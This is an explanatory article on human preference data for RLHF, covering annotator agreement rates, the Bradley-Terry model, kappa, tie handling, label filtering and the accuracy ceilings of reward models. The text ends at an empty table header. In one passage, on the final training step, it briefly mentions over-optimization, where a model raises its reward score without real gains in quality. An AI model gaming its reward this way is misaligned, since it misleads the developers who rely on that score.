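# Why People Agree on Only Two Thirds to Three Quarters of AI Preference Judgments, and What That Means for the Target of Alignment

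## Preference labels, reward models and four explanations of disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it where they cannot write down a rule for a good output, such as when deciding which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and remains a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, divides later-stage training into three kinds. In instruction fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it practises on tasks whose answers a program can check. The third kind, preference fine-tuning, mostly shapes style and other qualities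 that are hard to quantify, and RLHF is its dominant method.

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers often agree on which is better only about 65 to 75 percent of the time, and models that predict these judgments are about as accurate. The reasons people disagree affect what a developer should train the assistant to do.

### From a preference pair to a trained assistant

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two candidate replies. In an example from Lambert's textbook, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply bluntly tells the user that they will be fine and should run through the slides, sleep and stop worrying. The other is warmer. It calls the stress normal, suggests practicing once and choosing one or two main points, and encourages the user to rest. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user,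 reads both replies and picks the better one.

Some interfaces let the annotator mark a tie, and others ask how much better the preferred response is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. Most of this detail is lost before training because, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the annotator's judgment to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. The dataset does not record the annotator's reasons.

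The standard recipe for the next steps comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers that the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for a response instead of the next word.

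In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model guards against over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. If most annotators picked the warm reply to the panicking user, and warm replies to similar prompts, the assistant becomes warmer in general, including towards people who wanted the blunt reply.

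To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so for most pairs nobody knows whether a second contractor would have chosen differently. The contractors also had to infer from a line or two of text what the users who wrote the prompts wanted.

Developers have since changed parts of this training method. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Many teams now take labels from AI models, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Both variants still use pairs of responses with one marked as better.

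### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from winners to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let *d* be the reward margin, meaning the score of response A minus the score of response B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If the warm reply scores one point more than the blunt one, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent. A margin of 2 gives 88 percent, and a margin of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into large-scale reward learning and compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players'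 ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training uses the same formula to infer scores from annotators' choices. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. With a margin of 1 in favour of the warm reply, the loss is 0.31 if an annotator picks the warm reply and 1.31 if the annotator picks the blunt one. If 73 of 100 annotators pick the warm reply, the total loss is lowest at a margin of almost exactly 1, so training pushes the score difference towards that value.

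This model treats the other 27 votes as chance, as if every vote were a toss of the same weighted coin. But the same margin of 1 fits both a crowd in which each person chooses the warm reply 73 percent of the time and a crowd in which 73 people always choose it and 27 never do.

Christiano and colleagues made the assumption of error explicit by adding a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious. This caps the predicted probability of preferring either option at 95 percent, however large the difference in predicted reward. Their annotators compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, given a short description of the goal. A lapse in attention is a reasonable explanation for disagreement about whether a robot is doing a backflip, but a weaker one for disagreement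 about how to talk to somebody who is panicking.

Later refinements often keep the same idea. Some researchers give each annotator a reliability parameter, so that careful people's votes count for more. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, points out that this reduces all the differences between annotators to one number that stays fixed across every kind of prompt. Someone who consistently prefers blunt replies would then be rated a poor judge of warmth, when in fact they have a different taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that the standard pipeline treats dissent as unwanted noise, often by taking a majority vote before training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a milder view and recommends reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation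 to a complex feedback process. On that reading, the score is useful for the kinds of pairs that people actually judged, but it need not correspond to anything they all want.

### How researchers measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, gives the example of two obstetricians who each classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so their raw agreement is 85 percent. With more than two judges, researchers usually average over all pairs. If three of four annotators pick the warm reply and one picks the blunt reply, three of the six pairs agree, so raw agreement on that item is 50 percent.

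The same arithmetic applies to inter-annotator agreement, which compares different people's labels for the same pair of responses, and to self-agreement, which compares one person's labels for the same pair on two occasions.

Raw agreement flatters the judges, because two people who toss coins will still match half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that part. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

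kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two annotators who label 100 preference pairs and agree on 70 have a raw agreement of 0.70. If each picks the left-hand response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. Whenever chance agreement is one half, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so raw agreement of 65 to 75 percent gives a kappa of 0.30 to 0.50.

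Chance agreement can differ from one half when annotators use one label more often than the other. Suppose the researcher codes the same labels as "longer reply" and "shorter reply", and both annotators choose the longer one 80 percent of the time. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would match on 68 percent of pairs by chance, so a raw agreement of 70 percent would give a kappa of only 0.06. Readers can therefore learn little from a published kappa unless they know what the labels were and how often each annotator used them.

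Prediction accuracy is the share of pairs held back from training on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. The annotator's label counts as correct, whatever its quality. If annotators split on a pair, a reward model given only the text cannot match all of them, so every set of labels has an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor with the same information could reach. The InstructGPT reward models predicted their own contractors' choices 72.4 percent of the time. That is close to the 72.6 percent rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, but the two rates measure different things.

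### Four explanations of one disagreement

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge the replies to the panicking user. Ana picks the blunt one and Ben picks the warm one. They might differ for at least four reasons.

Ana may have been tired, skimmed the longer reply, or clicked the wrong button. Or she may have found the replies about equally good and picked one more or less at random. If she saw the same pair again under the same conditions, she could well choose the warm reply. This kind of variation is *noise*. A related case is what psychologists call a constructed preference, a judgment that a person forms on the spot from whatever happens to stand out. It carries some information about the person, but it can change with the setting.

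Ana may instead like directness and find sympathy from a machine irritating, so she would pick the blunt reply every time, while Ben would pick the warm one every time. Stable differences in people's preferences are called *pluralism*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which one user welcomes a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes the strong position that these differences are not annotation errors, and that discarding them throws away the diversity of values that developers say they want to respect.

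In another version of the story, Ana and Ben agree that the warm reply is kinder and that the blunt one is quicker to read at a stressful moment. The label then depends on how much weight kindness and speed each get. This is *conflict between objectives*. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes how an ordinary comparison compresses several reasons into a single choice. The conflict is sharper when safety is at stake. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For some requests, that change alone could reverse which answer is better.

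The last possibility is that Ana and Ben answered different questions. The user did not say whether they wanted comfort or a plan, or whether the slides were finished. If Ana pictured somebody who needed a push and Ben pictured somebody close to tears, both may have chosen correctly for the user they had in mind. Annotation instructions can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. *Underspecification* occurs when a prompt or instruction has several reasonable readings with different best answers.

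Instructions can also leave open whose judgment the annotator is supposed to give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who judge according to the developers' wishes, annotators who supply evidence about some independent standard, and annotators who have the authority to decide for themselves. Most published instructions do not make clear which role the annotator has, and the paper suggests that this may partly explain low agreement rates. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies the instructions.

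These explanations overlap. Suppose everyone scores the warm reply 9 out of 10 for support and 4 for brevity, and the blunt reply 3 for support and 8 for brevity. An annotator who puts weight *w* on support and 1 − *w* on brevity prefers the warm reply whenever *w* is above 0.4. If Ana's weight is always 0.2 and Ben's is always 0.7, the conflict between objectives is also a case of pluralism, because their weights are stable but different. If Ana's weight drifts from 0.35 in the morning to 0.45 in the afternoon, the same conflict produces noise. If the instructions could have set the weight at 0.6 but did not mention it, the disagreement is also due to underspecification.

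Underspecification can also be mistaken for pluralism. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent labels and will appear to have a settled and unusual taste, when the annotator actually differs from others in how they interpret the word.

### Why the explanation matters

If the disagreement is noise, there is one right ranking, and the labels are imperfect evidence of it. Collecting more labels will give a more accurate estimate of that ranking. The assistant should aim at the answer that careful judges would converge on, and the developer has some reason to train it to be more consistent than any single annotator.

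If pluralism explains the disagreement, collecting more labels only measures the split more precisely. An assistant trained to follow the majority always gives Ana the reply she dislikes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that no system can match everyone's preferences, and suggested models that particular groups could adjust to their own. Where one answer has to serve everybody, the developer needs a defensible way to combine preferences, and majority vote is only one option. Zhang and colleagues would at least have the reward model represent the split, with a large margin where people agree and a small margin or a tie where they don't.

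When objectives conflict, someone has to decide how to weigh them, such as how much brevity to give up for kindness, or when safety overrides a user's wishes. Votes for one reply or the other do not record that decision in a form anyone can inspect. The target is a good balance for the situation, though some criteria may act as limits that popularity cannot outweigh.

When underspecification causes disagreement, annotators are missing information. Ghafouri and colleagues write that real differences in values, as in pluralism, may justify personalization, while differences in how people read the criteria call for better instructions. The assistant can often find out what the annotators had to guess. For example, it could ask the panicking user whether they would like help with the slides or a few minutes of reassurance.

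## The agreement and accuracy figures that datasets report

The range of 65 to 75 percent comes mostly from papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022. Later papers often quote these figures side by side, but they do not measure the same thing, because the teams compared different people, screened them differently and did not all treat ties the same way.

### The early figures, 2020 to 2022

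In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI asked annotators to pick the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. They selected and trained the annotators with unusual care. New annotators went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. When the researchers calculated agreement, they left out every comparison on which either person had expressed indifference.

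Two annotators agreed on only 72 percent of comparisons in the training data. On a subset that the researchers also judged, annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points. The researchers had written the instructions, yet their agreement rate was about the same as that of the annotators they had hired.

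Agreement depended heavily on how close the two summaries were in quality. The researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same fully trained model, and about 80 percent of the time when an earlier model's summary was compared with one written by a person. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or it may have led one researcher to adopt another's priorities. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Averaging out noise could explain the increase, but a majority vote also hides minority tastes.

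*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of this work, reports much lower agreement between its authors and their annotators, at 38 to 44 percent. These rates are not comparable with those for pairs because the annotators chose the best of several outputs, so two people guessing at random would have matched less than half the time.

Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to the whole range of requests that people sent to OpenAI's models. They screened annotators for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs. The annotators who passed agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a second group, hired through the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The two groups may have judged different material, but the result doesn't support the idea that screening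 alone produces agreement.

The researchers also split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4 percent on annotators from the training groups to 69.6 percent on those in the fifth. Most of what the reward models had learned from one set of annotators therefore carried over to others recruited in the same way.

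*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest of the well-known figures, about 63 percent, for how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, without checking whether they agreed with anyone else about the answers. Leaving out ties and the weakest preferences, as the dataset did, would normally raise agreement.

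This figure comes from only about 320 examples, and the researchers suspected the sample was poor because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Four years later, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the 63 percent as inter-annotator agreement, although it measures how often the workers agreed with the researchers.

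### How ties change the figure

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, shows how much the treatment of ties can change an agreement figure. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, to GPT-4, so many pairs had an obvious winner.

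When the researchers counted only votes that named a winner, two human judges agreed 81 percent of the time on the first turn and 82 percent on the second. For the same judges and answers, the rates fell to 63 and 67 percent when the researchers included ties as a third option and counted inconsistent votes as ties.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a third option lowers chance agreement from about a half to about a third. Correcting for this with the kappa formula gives

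- without ties: (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.62
- with ties: (0.63 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.45

Agreement is therefore lower with ties even after the correction. Excluding ties removed 242 of the 721 first-turn comparisons between humans. At least one judge had called a tie in each of these, and the published percentages imply that the two judges agreed in only about 27 percent of them. People disagree more about whether two answers are equally good than about which is better.

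Whether ties are counted also affects the well-known finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 matched human judges on 85 percent of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were excluded, but on 66 percent when they were included. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, the corresponding figures were 87 and 64 percent.

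Other teams remove the tie option, so annotators who see no difference have to choose one anyway. When annotators can declare ties, they do so at very different rates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so on about a quarter of pairs. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality, but some of them may have been honest reports that two images were about equally good.

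### What happens when developers remove disputed pairs

Newer datasets often report much higher agreement, partly because their developers filter the labels first. Nvidia documented this effect step by step in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five people labeled most pairs on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero, to discourage neutral answers. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between two labels much more than small ones.

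This kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. The researchers then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843. Finally, they dropped the pairs whose average label rounded to zero, 22 percent of the total, and kappa rose to 0.878.

Suppose four annotators label a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the pair is removed. If three annotators label a pair −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to zero. That pair is also removed, even though two of the three annotators chose the same response.

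Deleting data can raise the reported agreement without any annotator changing their mind. Suppose three people judge 100 pairs of responses, giving the same answer on 55 and splitting two to one on 45. In each split, only one of the three comparisons between annotators is a match, so raw agreement is (55 + 15) / 100, or 70 percent. If the developer deletes 30 of the split pairs, it rises to (55 + 5) / 70, or 86 percent. If the developer also discards the minority vote in the remaining 15, it rises to 100 percent.

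The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890 after a similar filter, but this time they include pairs with an average of zero. They credit recruitment, quality control and filtering together, so we can't tell from this figure how much the expertise contributed. They also found that annotators from one vendor gave firmer verdicts than those from another, and suggested that the first vendor might train its staff to do so.

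Readers cannot convert these kappas into percentages of matching choices. Suppose two annotators choose opposite responses, each by a slight margin. The weighting penalizes them no more than two annotators who choose the same response, one rating it "slightly" better and the other "much" better. Unweighted kappas are also hard to convert when nearly every label is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75 percent of one set of judgments, but kappa was −0.010.

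Developers filter out disputed labels because they consider them unreliable training data. But *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the ratings collected alongside the preferences, says that differences can stem from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as from misunderstanding. The dataset's developers and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. A filter based on the spread of votes cannot distinguish careless votes from unusual tastes. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the disputed pairs, put the weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 at only 0.389.

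Filtering by each person's own consistency avoids part of this problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat some judgments after three days. Slight preferences held up just 58.6 percent of the time, so the paper tested models only on strong ones. This keeps a minority taste if the person feels strongly about it, but it also makes the test easier than the choices people actually face.

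Filtering has a less clear effect on reward models than on agreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement did not help. However, Wang and colleagues note that models trained on the heavily filtered HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80 percent on a set of difficult chat comparisons, while models trained on Anthropic's data did not exceed 60 percent. Those datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

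### Expert judgments in 2026

Agreement in recent expert data is close to the old range when disputed pairs are kept. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports, with three experts from a pool of 16 comparing each pair. Raw agreement was 71.4 percent, and all three experts agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs.

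Agreement varied with the topic. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, or about 75 and 67 percent raw agreement if chance agreement is 50 percent. This difference is nearly as wide as the range given at the start of this section. The experts may have agreed more on law because factual questions leave less room for taste, or because errors were easier to spot in legal reports.

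*LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports a higher figure, around 80 percent. Its annotators worked from a detailed scoring guide, and each question came with a reference answer. Strong commercial models wrote more of the preferred responses and mid-sized models more of the rejected ones, so the quality gap was probably wide in many pairs. The check covered 5 percent of 1,331 pairs, or roughly 67 pairs, which had already passed verification. The guide may well have helped, but the figure reflects all of these conditions.

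### How accurately models predict human choices

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), by Frick, Li and colleagues, uses Chatbot Arena votes to test how well models predict ordinary users' choices. The benchmark contains 16,038 labelled pairs from 6,120 people, with responses from 20 leading models of the time. The best predictor in the 2024 results, a combination of several AI judges, matched the users' choices 68.6 percent of the time. That was less than nine points better than a baseline that used only response length, which matched them 59.8 percent of the time.

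The AI judges in that test are now old, but the figure changed little in the following year. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a series of reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million. A version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 65.3 percent on the PPE human votes, and a version with 8 billion, about thirteen times the size, scored 70.6 percent.

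The same 8-billion-parameter model did better on tests with clearer answers. It scored 75.1 percent on the part of PPE where a program or answer key determines which response is correct, and 82.6 percent on RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. It scored 93.7 percent on RewardBench, an older test that pairs good responses with clearly worse ones. However, Wang and colleagues note that correct and incorrect mathematical answers in RewardBench often have different formatting, so a model can pick the right one without checking the mathematics.

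Models can score low even when answers are verifiable. In the 2024 PPE results, the best model averaged 69 percent across five verifiable tests, no better than the best judge did on human votes. Scores reached 86 percent in competition mathematics but only 63 percent on graduate-level science questions. Low scores on verifiable tests and on human votes mean different things, because a model that misses a science question has failed to recognize the correct answer, while one that disagrees with a human vote may have picked the response that the next user would have chosen.

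Results from 2026 are similar. The system trained on the research-report comparisons predicted the experts' choices 65.7 percent of the time. Its developers treat the experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical upper bound, but a model can score higher because it can match the majority more often than two individuals match each other. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the right answer depends on what a particular user wants, the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 percent in every subject area.

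These modest scores are still useful to developers. Frick and colleagues used different reward models to train copies of the same assistant, and collected 12,190 user votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the assistant's popularity better than its accuracy on verifiable answers did. This relationship weakened slightly after the researchers adjusted the votes for style, which suggests that the reward models had partly learned how users like answers to look.

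In the table below, a dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Dataset | Year | Comparison | Tie rule | Agreement | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Two annotators; annotator and researcher | Indifferent votes left out | 72%; 77% on a subset | 66.5% on news summaries, where annotators agreed 66.9% |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Two annotators | Not stated with the figure | 72.6% screened; 77.3% unscreened | 72.4% on familiar annotators; 69.6% on new ones |
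| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Researcher and crowdworker | Ties and weakest preferences left out | About 63% | — |
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | 2023 | Two expert judges | Ties left out; ties kept | 81–82%; 63–67% | GPT-4: 85%; 66% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Three to five annotators | No tie option; zero averages removed in the last step | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw; 0.878 filtered | 94.1% on RewardBench |
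| PPE human votes, Frick and colleagues | 2024 | One user and a model | Not stated with the figure | — | 68.6% (2024); 70.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model (2025) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Three to five annotators | No tie option; zero averages kept | Weighted kappa 0.890 filtered | 82.4% on RM-Bench |
| Research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2026 | Three experts | Not stated with the figure | 71.4% | 65.7% |
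| Legal answers, *LegalRewardBench* | 2026 | Double-blind human check | Not stated with the figure | Around 80% | — |

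## What an agreement rate can and cannot prove

If two people agree on 70 percent of preference pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting one person's choices lies between 70 and about 82 percent. Researchers often wrongly conclude that it cannot exceed 70 percent. The ceiling can be higher still when the model has to match a majority vote. The agreement rate also does not show why people disagree.

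### From agreement to the accuracy ceiling

For a single preference pair, let *p* be the share of annotators who prefer response A, and let *q* = 2*p* − 1. When opinion splits evenly, *q* is 0, and when everyone picks the same response, it is 1 or −1. Two randomly chosen annotators agree if both pick A or both pick B, so the chance that they agree is

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + q²) / 2

Now suppose a model knows *p* but not who will judge the pair. Its best strategy is to name the more popular response every time. It is then right with a probability equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is (1 + |q|) / 2. If E stands for the average over all pairs in a dataset, then

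- agreement: a = (1 + E[q²]) / 2
- accuracy ceiling: c = (1 + E|q|) / 2

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) expresses the same quantity as an error rate called the Bayes error, which is the average of the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

Since |q| is never more than 1, squaring it never makes it larger, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate. The average of |q| also cannot exceed the square root of the average of q². Together, these two facts give

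a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For an agreement rate of 0.70, the upper limit is (1 + √0.40) / 2, or about 0.82. Developers often collect three labels per pair and keep the majority vote, which raises the upper limit because an unpopular response rarely wins two votes out of three.

| Agreement | Ceiling for one annotator's label | Ceiling for the majority of three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65–77% | 65–87% |
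| 70% | 70–82% | 70–91% |
| 75% | 75–85% | 75–94% |

The derivation assumes that annotators choose one of two responses, with no ties. It also assumes that they judge independently and are exchangeable, meaning that the person who supplies the test label is drawn at random from the same pool as the others. Finally, it assumes that the model's only input is the pair, so a model that is also given the annotator's identity may exceed the ceiling.

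The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6 percent of the time. If they could not declare ties, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one contractor's choice was somewhere between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. The reward model's accuracy of 72.4 percent could therefore have been anywhere from 0.2 to 11.2 points below the maximum.

Simulations also show that a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who chose labels at random according to the same probability formula, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. Because both annotators followed the same formula, they could equally be one person judging twice, so a person's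 agreement with themselves is not a ceiling on a model's agreement with them either.

In further simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, how much they differed and how much relevant information the model lacked. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it beat inter-annotator agreement in 26 of 27 settings. In the exception, two very consistent annotators followed the same rule and the model lacked an important piece of information. Systematic differences between the annotators usually widened the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

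### Two datasets with 70 percent agreement

Consider two imaginary datasets. In the steady-majority dataset, 81.6 percent of annotators prefer the same response on every pair. In the all-or-nothing dataset, annotators split evenly on 60 percent of pairs and agree unanimously on the other 40 percent. Both have the same agreement rate:

- steady majority: 0.816² + 0.184² = 0.70
- all or nothing: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.70

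The two datasets' accuracy ceilings are at opposite ends of the possible range. In the steady-majority dataset, a model that always picks the popular response matches the next annotator 82 percent of the time. In the all-or-nothing dataset, no model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs, so accuracy cannot exceed 70 percent. If the test labels are majority votes of three, the ceiling rises to 91 percent in the steady-majority dataset. It stays at 70 percent in the all-or-nothing dataset, because a majority of three votes on an evenly split pair is equally likely to favor either response.

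A developer whose reward model scores 70 percent therefore needs to know which dataset is closer to the real one, because the model can still gain 12 points on individual labels in one case and none in the other.

Three labels per pair cannot distinguish the two datasets. In both, three annotators agree unanimously on 55 percent of pairs and split two to one on 45 percent. With two options and exchangeable annotators, the unanimous share depends only on the agreement rate a and equals (3a − 1) / 2. The datasets begin to differ with a fourth label. Four annotators would split two against two on 13.5 percent of pairs in the steady-majority dataset and on 22.5 percent in the all-or-nothing dataset.

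Treating the observed votes as the true shares, so that a two-to-one vote means *p* is two thirds, tends to overstate the ceiling on accuracy. With three labels per pair, this method gives a ceiling of 85 percent for both datasets, which is higher than 70 percent agreement allows. Ushio and colleagues prove that, on average, too few labels per item make the best possible accuracy look higher than it is.

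They also show that doubling the number of labels per item roughly halves the error for items with a clear majority, while evenly split items need about four times as many labels for the same reduction. In a two-class image dataset with about 50 labels per image, the error was at most 0.28 percentage points because nearly all the images were easy. With 50 labels per pair, the all-or-nothing dataset would still appear to have a ceiling of about 73 percent instead of 70.

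Developers also cannot read the ceiling off a reward model's probabilities, even if the model is calibrated, meaning that responses it gives a 70 percent chance of winning do win 70 percent of the time. If developers shuffle the order of the responses in each pair, a useless model that always gives the first response a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would suggest a ceiling of 50 percent.

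The choice of assumptions also matters with real data. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) used simulations to examine what a researcher can conclude from 70 percent agreement. The simulations used 343 web pages that people had labelled for how controversial they were. Depending on how the simulation modelled the truth and human error, a human-like judge typically scored between 0.64 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest figure came from a simulation that treated the overall agreement rate as each label's chance of being right. That simulation was too pessimistic, because a real system had already scored 0.856 on the same pages.

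All these ceilings limit how well a model can predict people's labels, not how often it can pick the better response. If the popular response in the steady-majority dataset is better every time, a model that always picks it makes no mistakes, yet matches only 82 percent of the labels. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that when a true answer exists and there are many annotators, the annotators' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate, or about 84 percent when agreement is 70 percent. This assumes that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. A high agreement rate does not prove that annotators are accurate, since they could all favor long answers, and no agreement rate proves that a true answer exists.

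### One split with several causes

Any of the four explanations could account for the evenly split pairs in the all-or-nothing dataset. For the panicking user, annotators may find the two replies about equally good and pick at random. They may instead divide evenly between Ana's taste for bluntness and Ben's taste for warmth, between giving more weight to support and giving more to brevity, or between picturing a user who wants comfort and picturing one who wants a plan.

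If an anonymous annotator gives one label to each pair, all four explanations produce the same data. Everyone picks the same response on the unanimous pairs, and each response wins half the time on the others. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between a rater's reported label and true internal judgment, but a dataset of single labels contains only the reported labels. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that summary statistics such as kappa do not show whether low agreement comes from errors, subjectivity or underspecified guidelines.

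*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous choices between two responses reveal which way opinion leans overall, but that no number of these choices, even across many prompts, can distinguish between two explanations that imply the same choice probabilities.

It is also hard to tell whether an individual label is wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes a label that is equally likely to be faithful to the Bradley-Terry model or flipped. Even if the developer knows the true reward margin *d*, the best possible test misclassifies the label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 50 percent for a margin of 0, 27 percent for a margin of 1 and 5 percent for a margin of 3. Wrong labels are therefore hardest to detect on close pairs, where people also disagree most.

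Other kinds of data can separate the explanations. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 result that one comparison per user is not enough to recover how much users value each option on average. Repeated comparisons by the same user in the same situation add the missing information by showing how consistently that user chooses.

The table below gives predictions for idealized datasets with 70 percent agreement. The top row uses the steady-majority dataset and assumes that one response is better and that everyone's errors are independent. The other rows use the all-or-nothing dataset. "Knowing the annotator" means the model has enough of that person's past choices to learn any stable pattern.

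| Explanation | Repeat judgments | More annotators per pair | Knowing the annotator | Adding missing context | Judging criteria separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
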